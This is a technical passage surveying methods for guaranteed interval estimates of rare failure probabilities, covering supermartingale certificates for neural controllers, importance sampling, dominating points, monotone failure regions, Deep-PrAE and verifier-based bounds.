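Decisive chains also allow a numerical method that gives an interval certain to contain $p$. The method follows all paths from the start and tracks the probability that has reached failure, the probability that has reached safety, and the remainder. The true $p$ lies between the probability that has reached failure and the sum of that probability and the remainder, so the method continues until the remainder is small enough. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad wrote what is, to their knowledge, the first implementation, and they can apply it to the proposal as well as to the original chain. Their implementation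 merges paths that arrive in the same state and processes the most probable states first. They also had to build a data structure for adding numbers of very different sizes, because the method did not converge with ordinary addition.

On a small infinite chain with two states per level, the numerical method found $p=0.0258657$ to within $10^{-8}$ in 10 milliseconds. Sampling took 135 seconds to estimate $p$ as 0.02586 to within $10^{-4}$. The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so matching the numerical precision would take 100 million times as many runs, or more than 400 years. The bound was also fairly loose for this chain, since $h(s_0)$ is $2/3$ and $r$ is therefore about 26.

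The comparison changes for probabilistic pushdown automata, which are systems with a stack of symbols. At each step, a rule replaces the top symbol with zero or more symbols. Each applicable rule has probability proportional to its weight, which may depend on the stack height $n$. The height serves as the level. Since the state includes every symbol on the stack, the number of states can grow exponentially with the height.

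One of the two automata in the experiments isn't decisive. It starts with the single symbol A, and the question is how likely the stack is to become empty. An A turns into B or C with equal probability. A B disappears with weight 10 or turns into AA with weight $10+n$. A C turns into A with weight 10 or into BB with weight $10+n$. Only a B can lower the stack, so the divergence condition depends on the states with B on top, where the stack rises with probability

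$$\frac{10+n}{20+n}.$$

This is at least 0.6 when the height is at least 5, so the user can take $b=0.6$ and $n_0=4$. The stack starts where $h=1$, and the proposal serves only to make the runs end.

The probability of emptying this stack is 0.516318, and all the computed intervals contained it. Sampling was always faster than the numerical method, though their speeds were close when Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad chose the walk's up-probability $a$ well. The choice of $a$ strongly affected the numerical method but hardly affected sampling.

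The other automaton, whose answer is 0.3151, is decisive, so both methods also work on it without importance sampling. The numerical method was very fast with $a=0.6$ but became impractical as $a$ moved away from that value. In about 120 experiments at 99% confidence, one sampling interval missed the answer, about as many as that confidence level allows.

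## Bounds from certificates for neural-network controllers

The coupling method uses the reduced chain only to compute the function $h$, and the coupling only to prove that $h$ satisfies the one-step condition. Any other function that satisfies the condition gives the same guarantee. Researchers who verify neural-network controllers already compute such functions, called supermartingale certificates, for systems with continuous states.

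### The superharmonic condition

Suppose $h$ is a function of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 on every failure state. Write $s'$ for the state after one step from $s$. The condition is

$$\mathbb E_P\big[h(s')\mid s\big]\ \le\ h(s)$$

in every state $s$ from which the run continues. With continuous states, the expected value is an integral instead of a sum.

The condition gives an upper bound on $p$ without any simulation. Along a run, the values of $h$ form a non-negative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality (which also limited the gambler's winnings in the betting argument for confidence sequences) states that

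$$\Pr\big(h \text{ ever reaches } 1\big)\ \le\ h(s_0).$$

The bound follows from stopping each run as soon as $h$ is at least 1. Since $h$ never rises on average, its expected value at the end is at most $h(s_0)$. This expected value is also at least the probability that $h$ reaches 1, because $h$ ends at 1 or more in the runs that reach 1 and is never negative in the others. Every failing run reaches a state where $h$ is at least 1, so $p\le h(s_0)$.

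The proposal is the same as before. It moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s,s')\,h(s')/h(s)$ and sends any missing probability to the safe end state. The one-step ratios telescope, but $h$ may now be above 1 at the failure state $\omega_n$ where the run ends:

$$L(\omega)=\frac{h(s_0)}{h(\omega_n)}\ \le\ h(s_0).$$

So $h(s_0)$ is both a bound on the failure probability and a weight bound $M$.

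The user can also replace $h$ by $\min(h, 1)$. The capped function still satisfies the condition, since capping the next value at 1 can only lower its expected value, which is therefore at most $h(s)$ and at most 1. Every failing run then has weight exactly $h(s_0)$, so the number of failures gives a Clopper–Pearson interval. The user also has to prove the condition only where $h$ is below 1, since it holds automatically elsewhere.

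For example, suppose a certificate proves that $p$ is at most $10^{-6}$, and 100 of 10,000 runs under the proposal fail. The 95% interval for $p$ is then about $8.1\times10^{-9}$ to $1.22\times10^{-8}$. The certificate alone allows any value from 0 to $10^{-6}$, and crude Monte Carlo would need about ten billion runs to produce 100 failures.

For some systems no useful $h$ exists. One example, from *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is a system with Gaussian noise that has to stay in a bounded region forever. A large enough disturbance will eventually push it out, so $p$ is 1 and $h(s_0)$ can't be below 1. The problem disappears if the run ends when the system reaches a target, or if there is a deadline and $h$ also depends on the time left.

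### Lyapunov functions and subsolutions

Specialists in rare-event simulation have used similar functions for a long time, mostly to prove that a method is efficient. Blanchet and Glynn (2008), in *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks*, start from a function $v$ that approximates the true failure probability. Their proposal moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

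$$P(s,s')\,\frac{v(s')}{w(s)},\qquad w(s)=\mathbb E_P\big[v(s')\mid s\big].$$

A failing run then has weight $v(s_0)/v(\omega_n)$ multiplied by $w/v$ at each state it left. If $v$ is superharmonic, these extra factors are at most 1. An approximation usually isn't superharmonic everywhere, so Blanchet and Glynn bound the mean square of the weights instead. They look for a second function $g$, called a Lyapunov function, such that

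$$w(s)\;\mathbb E_P\big[v(s')\,g(s')\mid s\big]\ \le\ g(s)\,v(s)^2.$$

If $g$ is bounded away from zero, and $g$ and $v$ are at least 1 on failure states, the mean square $E_Q[Z^2]$ is at most a constant times $v(s_0)^2g(s_0)$. A superharmonic $v$ satisfies this inequality with $g=1$, because the left-hand side is then $w(s)^2$. In this case the mean square is at most $v(s_0)^2$, which also follows from the weight bound.

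Siegmund's 1976 method, which Blanchet and Glynn recover as a special case, already has a weight bound. Suppose the steps of a random walk are normal with mean $-0.5$ and standard deviation 1, and the walk fails if it ever rises more than 20 above its start. The walk starts at $-20$ relative to the failure level. The expected value of $e^X$ for a step $X$ is 1, so $h(y)=e^y$ satisfies the condition with equality. Under the resulting proposal, the steps have mean $+0.5$ and every run fails. No weight exceeds $e^{-20}$, or about $2.1\times10^{-9}$, while the true $p$ is about $1.2\times10^{-9}$. The weights differ slightly because runs overshoot the level by different amounts, so Gaffke's interval is a good choice.

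For heavy-tailed steps, Blanchet and Glynn build $v$ from a formula for $p$ that becomes accurate only as the failure level rises. They prove that the relative error stays bounded as the level rises. To get a guaranteed interval at a particular level, a user would have to work out the constants in the proof and then apply Chebyshev's inequality.

Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, take this limit from the start. They consider the average of $n$ terms from a Markov chain and look for a function $W(x,t)$ of the running sum divided by $n$ and the fraction of steps completed. The function $W$ has to satisfy a differential inequality, which makes it a subsolution of what they call the Isaacs equation. Roughly speaking, $e^{-nW/2}$ then behaves like a superharmonic function when $n$ is large. If $W\le0$ on the failure set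 at the end of the run, then

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ -\frac1n\ln E_Q[Z^2]\ \ge\ W(0,0).$$

This allows the mean square to be $n^{10}$ times $e^{-nW(0,0)}$. For $n=100$, this factor is $10^{20}$, so the theorem doesn't give a usable bound for any particular $n$.

In *On Lyapunov Inequalities and Subsolutions for Efficient Importance Sampling*, Blanchet, Glynn and Leder (2009) show that the subsolution condition is a limit of a Lyapunov inequality that holds at finite $n$ and gives sharper results. For queues in series, earlier work had shown only that the computation required by a subsolution-based method grows more slowly than exponentially. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in common circumstances, a suitably smoothed version requires polynomial computation, no more than solving the chain's linear equations. Finding a Lyapunov function takes ingenuity, and they recommend starting from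 a subsolution.

### Training and checking a neural certificate

A neural certificate is a neural network that computes $h$. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, consider systems in which the next state is a known function of the current state, the controller's action and a random disturbance. The disturbance is bounded and has a known distribution. The system should reach a target region without entering an unsafe one. To prove that it fails with probability at most $q$ from every permitted start, $h$ must satisfy three requirements:

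- It is at most $q$ at every permitted start.
- It is at least 1 in the unsafe region.
- Outside the target, wherever it is below 1, its expected value falls by at least some fixed positive amount at each step.

(Badings and colleagues use a function that is $1/q$ times as large, which makes no difference.) The strict decrease in the third requirement prevents the system from running forever without reaching the target.

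The method alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a requirement fails. The verifier then tries to prove the requirements for all states. It divides the state space into small cells, computes bounds on $h$ within each cell, and checks the expected decrease at the cell's centre. The check includes a margin for how much the functions involved can change between the centre and the edge, so that it holds for the whole cell. If a cell fails, the verifier either splits it or returns it to the learner as a counterexample. The learner adjusts both the controller and the certificate, so the final proof applies to the adjusted controller.

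A very small $q$ makes this difficult. With $q=10^{-6}$, $h$ has to rise from at most $10^{-6}$ at the start to 1 in the unsafe region, so it must be steep somewhere. The verifier uses one steepness limit for the entire state space, and near the start the resulting margin has to be smaller than $10^{-6}$, which requires extremely small cells.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of $h$, which has to rise by only 13.8. The margin is then a percentage of $h$ instead of a fixed amount. In one of their worked examples, with $q=10^{-4}$, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in every dimension. They also found a better way to limit a network's steepness.

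Two other studies cover continuous time, where the expected rate of change of $h$ replaces its expected value after one step. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, also train on samples and then verify cell by cell. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, combine training and verification by penalizing the worst possible violation in each cell, so the certificate is proved once the penalty reaches zero.

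### What researchers have certified so far

The table lists the main results that hold over the whole state space. The probability is the proven chance of reaching the target safely.

| Study | System | Dimension | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | four benchmarks | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 8 minutes |
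| Badings and colleagues | planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 7 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | preliminary test | 4 | 0.9999 | within 90 minutes |
| Neustroev and colleagues, rerun by Kong and colleagues | inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.95 | 2 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | inverted pendulum, new controller | 2 | 0.95 | 5 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Lorenz system, new controller | 3 | 0.95 | 4 hours |
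| Kong and colleagues | tilt-rotor aircraft, new controller | 3 | 0.95 | 23 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 0.95 | 32 hours |

The times are only roughly comparable because the studies used different hardware and kinds of systems. The four-dimensional test succeeded for only five of ten random seeds. Verification at probability 0.999999 failed for the planar robot. The method verified the highest probabilities within ten minutes only for the other three-dimensional system, although the text of the paper claims this more broadly. The baseline without the two improvements reached at most 0.999 on the two-dimensional benchmarks and failed on one of them at every probability tested.

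The five-dimensional result is for geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process, with no neural controller. Kong and colleagues chose this process because they could add dimensions without changing its structure. The neural controllers in their study have at most three dimensions.

All these methods divide the state space into cells, and a grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in five. Splitting only the difficult cells reduces the number needed. Kong and colleagues used about 7,300 cells in three dimensions, 61,000 in four and 342,000 in five, while the method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory in three. But the computing time of Kong and colleagues still rose from 11 minutes in three dimensions to 32 hours in five, or about 13 times per dimension. If that trend continued, certifying a 12-variable system like the quadrotor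 in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* would take more than 200,000 years.

### Sampling from a certificate

No published study seems to have used a neural certificate as an importance-sampling proposal. In the closest work, Arief and colleagues train a network to recognise failing inputs and call the result an efficiency certificate, but it isn't a superharmonic function.

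One obstacle is that the probability of moving to the safe end state depends on the one-step expectation of $h$, which has no simple formula when $h$ is a neural network and the noise is continuous.

If the user knows the distribution of the noise, an upper bound on the expectation is enough. The verifier of Badings and colleagues already computes one. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, and for each cell $C$ it has the probability $P(C)$ and an upper limit $U_C$ on $h$ after a step with a disturbance from $C$. Once the verifier has added its margin to each $U_C$, the inequality it has proved is

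$$\sum_C P(C)\,U_C\ \le\ h(s).$$

The simulator can therefore pick cell $C$ with probability $P(C)\,U_C/h(s)$ and move to the safe end state if it picks none. If it picks a cell, it draws a disturbance from within $C$, computes the next state $s'$, and keeps $s'$ with probability $h(s')/U_C$. If it rejects $s'$, it moves to the safe end state. The limits $U_C$ cancel, so each next state $s'$ has probability $P(s,s')\,h(s')/h(s)$, as the proposal requires.

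Once a run reaches a state where $h$ is at least 1, the user can simulate the rest of it under the original distribution, and the weight stays at $h(s_0)$. *Efficient Rare-event Simulation for Perpetuities* (2012) likewise caps its Lyapunov function at 1 and doesn't apply importance sampling where the function reaches the cap. The certificate doesn't limit how long a run can stay where $h$ is at least 1. The user can count a run that takes too long as a failure, which keeps the upper end of the interval valid.

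This construction doesn't work with a simulator that only returns random next states. The user could instead draw 100 candidate next states, choose one with probability proportional to $h$, and multiply the weight by the candidates' average $h$ divided by the chosen state's $h$. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the candidates' average can exceed $h(s)$ by chance, and these excesses multiply over many steps. The weight is then no longer bounded by $h(s_0)$, so the guarantee is lost.

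Simulators advance a continuous-time system in small time steps, and a certificate that satisfies the condition in continuous time may violate it for the stepped system. A strict guarantee would need a certificate for the stepped system or an exact simulation of the continuous one.

A certificate bounds the failure probability from every permitted start, while the sampled interval applies only to a single start or a stated distribution of starts. For a distribution, the user can draw each start with probability proportional to its original probability times $h$. Every failing run then has the same weight, the average of $h$ over the original distribution.

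### Loose certificates

A loose certificate widens the interval, as an overly pessimistic reduced chain does. Kong and colleagues certified their controllers at 0.95, but the controllers reached the target safely in every simulation. Suppose such a controller fails once in a million runs and $h(s_0)$ is 0.05. Then 10,000 runs under the proposal will most likely contain no failures, in which case the one-sided 95% bound is $1.5\times10^{-5}$. This is one-twentieth of the bound from the same number of crude runs, but 15 times the true value.

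The user can try to prove a smaller $q$. On the simplest benchmark of Badings and colleagues, certification took about 50 seconds at every probability from 0.8 to 0.999999. On the hardest two-dimensional benchmark, the time rose from 103 to 175 seconds. A larger network may also help. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), networks with more neurons came closer to the true probability, and neural certificates gave tighter bounds than linear ones.

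The verification will fail at some value of $q$, and the user can't tell whether the system fails that often or whether the network or the cells were inadequate. Sampling with the last certificate that passed would help to distinguish these cases, since the share of runs that fail estimates $p/h(s_0)$. If half of the runs fail, no certificate can prove a bound much below half of the current one. If none of 10,000 runs fail, the certificate is far too loose, but sampling already gives an upper bound thousands of times lower than the certificate's.

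### Certificates checked only on samples

Kong and colleagues offer a second method for systems with too many dimensions to divide into cells. They train a network as usual, then sample up to a million random states and recompute the last layer so that the requirements hold at all of them. In ten dimensions this took 94 seconds. Their theorem guarantees, with confidence $1-10^{-9}$, that the requirements hold everywhere except on a set $D$ containing at most 0.013% of the state space. They note that the reported safety probability of 0.999994 holds only if the requirements are also satisfied in $D$.

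In ten dimensions, a box with only 0.013% of the state space's volume can be 41% as wide as the whole space in every direction. The 0.013% figure also depends on how the user sampled the states, and the system may spend much of its time in a region that makes up very little of the volume.

The user cannot simply add the error probability of this check to the $\delta$ of the sampled interval, because $D$ can exist even when the check succeeds, and nothing bounds the weight of a run that passes through $D$. The addition would work if the check ruled out $D$ entirely, except with probability $10^{-9}$.

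Suppose $h(s_0)$ is $10^{-6}$, and the system enters $D$ in one run out of a thousand. Half of those runs then fail, so $p$ is at least $5\times10^{-4}$. If the network wrongly gives $h=10^{-8}$ in $D$, the proposal enters $D$ with probability

$$10^{-3}\times\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-6}}=10^{-5}.$$

A batch of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of never entering $D$. When that happens, the user reports an interval whose upper end is at most $10^{-6}$, which is at least 500 times too low. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses $p$ at least 90% of the time, and the runs contain no sign of a problem.

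To repair the bound, the user needs a limit on how often the original system enters $D$. Applying Ville's inequality up to the moment of entry gives

$$p\ \le\ h(s_0)+\Pr(\text{the run enters } D).$$

The user could estimate the last term from crude runs by checking the requirements at every state the runs visit. But even if no run enters $D$, the resulting bound is about $3/N$, the same as the crude bound on $p$.

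Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, learn what they call barrier certificates from sampled runs of a system with unknown dynamics. The sign of their function marks a state as safe or unsafe, but the function doesn't have to satisfy the condition that its expected value falls, so it provides no weight bound.

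Another approach is to test the certificate while the system is in use. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, adapt the betting argument from confidence sequences. Here the gambler starts with one unit and bets that $h$ will rise. After each step, the monitor multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda\,\big(h(s')-h(s)\big),$$

where $\lambda\ge0$ depends only on earlier steps and is small enough to prevent debt. If the certificate is valid, the bet isn't favourable to the gambler, so by Ville's inequality the money reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ in any one run. The monitor raises an alarm when this happens. It doesn't need to know the system's dynamics. (*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also deals with monitoring of this kind.)

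Cao, Wu and colleagues tested their monitor on a robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions as input. With a preset intervention after an alarm, the monitor reduced the number of unsafe runs. It added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but a wrong certificate may not raise one. In the example above, 999 out of 1,000 runs never enter $D$, so the monitor can't detect the error in those runs.

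## Bounds from the shape of the failure region

A supermartingale certificate requires a model of how the system moves from state to state. Without such a model, a user can still bound the weights of failing runs by knowing a region that contains all the failures. Suppose all the randomness in a run comes from an input $x$, such as a list of disturbances, with known distribution $P$. If every failing input lies in a region $R$ where the likelihood ratio is at most $M$, then no failing run has a weight above $M$. The intervals for bounded weights then apply, even if the simulator is a black box that only reports whether the run failed.

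The user has to prove that $R$ contains every failure. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, the region the Gaussian process learned for the quadrotor missed some failures. The method remains valid only because it uses a defensive mixture, whose weight bound is never below 1.

### Failures beyond a plane

Let $P$ be a standard Gaussian in any number of dimensions, and suppose the system can fail only on the far side of a plane at distance $r$ from the mean. Let $a$ be the point on the plane nearest the mean, and let the proposal be the same Gaussian centred at $a$. The weight is

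$$L(x)=e^{\,r^2/2-a\cdot x}.$$

Beyond the plane, $a\cdot x$ is at least $r^2$, so every failing run has a weight of at most $M=e^{-r^2/2}$.

At $r=5$, $M$ is about $3.7\times10^{-6}$. The probability of landing beyond the plane is $2.9\times10^{-7}$, which is already an upper bound on $p$. If 1,000 runs produce no failure, the 95% bound falls to

$$3.7\times10^{-6}\times\big(1-0.05^{1/1000}\big)\approx1.1\times10^{-8}.$$

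Crude Monte Carlo would need about 270 million clean runs for the same bound.

A better proposal draws only inputs beyond the plane. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) describes how. The simulator draws $x$ from $P$ and replaces its component perpendicular to the plane with a draw from the part of the normal distribution above $r$. Every failing run then has the same weight, $2.9\times10^{-7}$, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies directly. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of $8.6\times10^{-10}$, 13 times smaller than with the shifted Gaussian. The shifted Gaussian does worse because half of its runs fall short of the plane and many of the others land far beyond it, where the weights are small. Thinning would keep only about 77 of its 1,000 inputs.

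Knowing the plane's direction matters as much as knowing its distance. A sample from a standard Gaussian lands more than 5 from the mean with probability $3.7\times10^{-6}$ in two dimensions and 0.05 in 15 dimensions. In 15 dimensions, a user who knows only that no failure lies within distance 5 of the mean can therefore get a weight bound of 0.05, compared with $2.9\times10^{-7}$ for a user who also knows the direction.

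### Several planes

Failures may lie in several directions, so one plane may not be enough. A set of dominating points is a minimal set of failing points $a_1,\dots,a_J$ such that every failure lies beyond the plane through at least one of them, where each plane is perpendicular to the line from the mean to its point. Let $r_j$ be the distance of $a_j$ from the mean. The proposal is a mixture of Gaussians centred at these points, with shares $\alpha_j$. A failure beyond plane $j$ has a weight of at most $e^{-r_j^2/2}/\alpha_j$. Choosing shares proportional to $e^{-r_j^2/2}$ makes this limit the same for every plane, which gives

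$$M=\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-r_j^2/2}.$$

In the two-region example, where the system fails above 3 or below $-3.2$, this formula gives $M=0.017$. With 10,000 runs, thinning and Clopper–Pearson typically give an interval of about 0.00193 to 0.00215, which contains the true $p$ of 0.00204. The user needs to know only that the system never fails between $-3.2$ and 3.

Conditional sampling works here too. Let $B$ be the sum of the probabilities beyond the individual planes. Owen and colleagues pick a plane with probability proportional to the probability beyond it, then draw an input $x$ from beyond that plane. If $x$ lies beyond $S(x)$ planes, its weight is $B/S(x)$. Neither the weights nor the estimate can exceed $B$.

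They used this sampler to study an electrical grid with random supply and demand. The grid counts as failing when the phase difference between two connected points is too large. One case had 5,772 planes in 326 dimensions and a failure probability below $10^{-22}$. With 10,000 samples, the relative error was about 0.24%. Their theorem guarantees a relative error of at most 38% for that many planes and samples, regardless of how the planes overlap.

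In the grid model, the planes have explicit formulas. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds such planes by optimisation when failure means that the output of a known network exceeds a threshold. The network must be piecewise linear, like those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A mixed-integer program, which optimises over both continuous and yes-or-no variables, finds the failing input nearest the mean. The algorithm excludes everything beyond the plane through that input and searches the rest, stopping when the solver proves that no failures remain and therefore that the planes cover them all.

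Bai and colleagues prove only that the mean square of a run's contribution, divided by $p^2$, grows at most polynomially as the threshold rises. Since the algorithm returns every $a_j$, the user can also calculate $M$ and report a guaranteed interval. In a test with a random forest of three trees, the algorithm found a single dominating point. As failures became rarer, the relative error rose from about 2.5 to 5 with the algorithm's proposal and from 5 to 40 with a uniform proposal.

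### Monotone failure regions

Optimisation of this kind requires the formula for the network. For a black box, the user needs some assumption to infer anything about other inputs from a single run. Arief and colleagues assume that increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a success. Formally, the failure set is orthogonally monotone, which means that if $x$ fails and $x'$ is at least as large as $x$ in every coordinate, then $x'$ fails too.

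Under this assumption, one safe run at $x$ proves that every input with no coordinate larger than the corresponding coordinate of $x$ is also safe. These inputs form a box, and the union of the boxes over all safe runs is called the orthogonally monotone hull. Every failure is certain to lie outside the hull.

*Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of failure probabilities* (2010) uses the same idea for monotone computer models, where only the inputs whose outcomes earlier runs do not determine need further simulation. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews such methods and finds that all known deterministic bounds depend on such geometric conditions, which are hard to check. A Gaussian process can provide a region that contains the failures with high probability, but that probability depends on choosing a suitable process.

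Monotonicity can greatly tighten the bound on failure probability. Suppose a system has 15 independent standard normal disturbances and is monotone over the whole input space. If it survives a run in which all 15 are at 5, then any failure must have at least one disturbance above 5. Every failure therefore lies beyond at least one of 15 known planes, with $B=4.3\times10^{-6}$. If a thousand runs from the conditional sampler produce no failures, the 95% bound falls to $1.3\times10^{-8}$.

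Few systems would survive such a run. Suppose instead that the system fails when the sum of the disturbances exceeds 19.4. The boundary of the failure region is then a single plane at distance 5, so $p$ is again $2.9\times10^{-7}$. But no safe run can have all its disturbances above about 1.29, and we can prove at most 21% of the probability safe with a single box. Getting a small bound takes many boxes, whose union has many corners.

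### Deep-PrAE

Arief and colleagues use a neural network to smooth this edge. Their method is called Deep-PrAE. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, presented it for Gaussian inputs, and the later paper extends it to other distributions without heavy tails. It has two stages:

1. **Learning the region.** A general-purpose method such as cross-entropy produces a first batch of runs, and a ReLU network learns to separate the failures from the safe runs. The algorithm then sets the network's threshold to the highest value at which every input classified as safe lies inside the hull. A mixed-integer program checks this by searching for an input that the network classifies as safe but that no box contains.
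2. **Sampling.** The search for dominating points runs on the region that the network classifies as failing. Importance sampling from the resulting mixture then estimates the probability of that region.

The network can't miss a failure, because everything it classifies as safe lies inside the hull. It can only raise false alarms, which make the upper bound too high. The benefit is a simpler boundary with fewer dominating points. Sampling outside the hull directly is also valid, but the many corners lead to a large mixture and a high variance. (Arief and colleagues call this version the lazy learner.)

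The second stage only checks whether each input falls in the network's region, so it never runs the simulator. More samples in this stage give a better estimate of that region's probability, but only more or better-placed runs in the first stage can bring that probability closer to $p$.

The guarantee is called a relaxed efficiency certificate. It states that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\hat p<(1-\varepsilon)\,p\big)\ \le\ \delta$$

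for a number of samples that grows only polynomially in $\ln(1/p)$. If that number were known, $\hat p/(1-\varepsilon)$ would be a guaranteed upper bound. But the certificate describes only how the number grows, and doesn't say whether 10,000 samples are enough for a given system. It is therefore an efficiency statement about an upper bound, and it doesn't provide a finite-sample interval.

The dominating points that Deep-PrAE finds in its search already determine $M$, the upper bound on the weights. With the equal shares that Deep-PrAE uses and a standard Gaussian input, $M$ is $J\,e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin to the nearest dominating point. Applying Gaffke's interval to the second-stage weights then gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of the network's region, and therefore on $p$.

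The user can also run the simulator on the second-stage inputs and count only real failures. Arief and colleagues include this variant in their experiments, but warn that it has no efficiency certificate and could under-estimate $p$. Although the point estimate could be too low, the variant still gives a guaranteed interval for $p$ itself, because every real failure lies inside the network's region and so the same $M$ applies. If the second-stage inputs are a fresh sample, the interval can use all of $\delta$, because the containment is certain under monotonicity. The optimisation also assumes a practical limit on the size of each coordinate, so the user has to add the probability of exceeding that limit.

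### The experiments

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on four problems.

| Problem | Inputs | Dominating points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failure regions | 2 | 2 | upper and lower bounds contained $p$ |
| Outside a ball | 5 | 49 to 153 | upper bounds were valid |
| Random walk | 10 | not given | upper bounds at most 2.5 times $p$ |
| Car following | 15 | 42 | true $p$ unknown |

On the first problem, Deep-PrAE produced valid bounds even though its first-stage runs came from the single-Gaussian cross-entropy method, which finds only one of the two regions. The lazy learner's upper bound was up to 100 times higher than Deep-PrAE's, and in one illustrated case the learner needed 64 dominating points instead of two.

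The region outside a ball is a hard case because every point on the surface is a dominating point. Cross-entropy with mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians gave estimates that were too low, even though their reported errors were small. Deep-PrAE with 10 hidden units used 49 Gaussians and gave a valid upper bound with a much lower relative error than cross-entropy with 50 Gaussians. Larger networks followed the ball more closely and gave tighter bounds, but needed more dominating points.

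The driving problem has one car following another for 60 seconds. The lead car changes its throttle every four seconds, which gives 15 Gaussian inputs, and the run fails if the cars collide. Crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Compared with Deep-PrAE, the lazy learner took four times as long to find the 5,644 dominating points it needed and had three times the relative error. Importance splitting and cross-entropy with one Gaussian both gave stable estimates, but Arief and colleagues concluded that these were too low, because the variant that counts real failures and cross-entropy with 64 Gaussians both gave higher ones. They calculated that Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash probability is below $10^{-8}$ with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo.

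### When a driver's failures are monotone

The following car in this experiment uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula rather than a learned driver, which sets the acceleration from the car's speed, the gap and the difference between the two cars' speeds. To check monotonicity, Arief and colleagues sampled points on two-dimensional slices through the first five of the 15 inputs, with the other inputs fixed. The crashes looked monotone on every slice, but elsewhere in the paper they describe this problem only as close to monotone. If so, some failures may lie inside the hull, and the upper bound is not guaranteed to hold.

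One reason to expect exceptions is that when the lead car brakes harder early on, the car behind slows down too, so a later emergency stop happens at a lower speed and may be less dangerous. A learned driver can add other exceptions, for example by ignoring gentle braking but reacting strongly to hard braking, so that a moderate disturbance causes a crash and a larger one doesn't. Noise in a camera image may have no direction that is always worse.

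We can prove monotonicity when the dynamics preserve an ordering of the states by danger. If a worse state and a larger disturbance always lead to a worse next state, then by induction, making the disturbances larger can't prevent a failure. The coupling proof for the queues uses the same kind of argument. The argument doesn't work directly for car following, because a smaller gap makes the second car slow down, so the next state has a more dangerous gap but a safer speed.

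Simulation can disprove monotonicity but can't establish it well enough to guarantee the bound. The first-stage runs test it without extra simulation, since a failing run inside the box of a safe run is a counterexample. A user could also test $N$ random pairs of ordered inputs. If none of them violates the assumption, the share of violating pairs is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, but the failure probability can exceed the bound even when that share is tiny.

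### Removing inputs that a verifier has proved safe

Neural-network verification can enclose the failures without assuming monotonicity. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's input space into boxes. It then uses CROWN, an existing tool that computes proven limits on a network's outputs, to try to show that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The algorithm repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability, using sampled points to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

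If $V$ is the total probability of the unsafe boxes and $U$ is the probability that remains undecided, then $p$ lies between $V$ and $V+U$. Li and colleagues report this range and don't sample the undecided part. Doing so would be simple, since the user can pick an undecided box in proportion to its probability and draw a Gaussian input restricted to that box. (The undecided part includes the tails that the algorithm leaves out when it begins with a large bounded region.) If $l$ and $u$ are the Clopper–Pearson limits for the share of these inputs that fail, the guaranteed interval for $p$ is

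$$V+U\,l\ \le\ p\ \le\ V+U\,u.$$

For nine five-input networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, $U$ was between 1.5% and 7.6%. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, $U$ was between 8% and 65%. In the best ACAS Xu case, verification took 47 seconds, and the inputs it found unsafe had essentially zero probability. If 10,000 inputs from the undecided part then produced no failures, the 95% bound would be $4.6\times10^{-6}$, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ from 10,000 crude runs.

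Crude sampling would need 65 times as many runs to match this improvement. Each run here is a single pass through a small network, so the extra runs take very little time, and crude sampling for the same 47 seconds would probably give a better bound. Removing the safe boxes is worthwhile when each run is a slow simulation of a whole system, or when the verifier can leave far less than 1% undecided.

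Other recent work could supply the enclosing region. To speed up verification, *Out of the Shadows* (2025) repeatedly shrinks the input set to a region that still contains every unsafe input. A sampler could draw from that region, although the paper doesn't use it this way. Describing the unsafe region exactly is infeasible for large networks because the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) therefore accepts regions that are safe or unsafe with high confidence rather than certainty.

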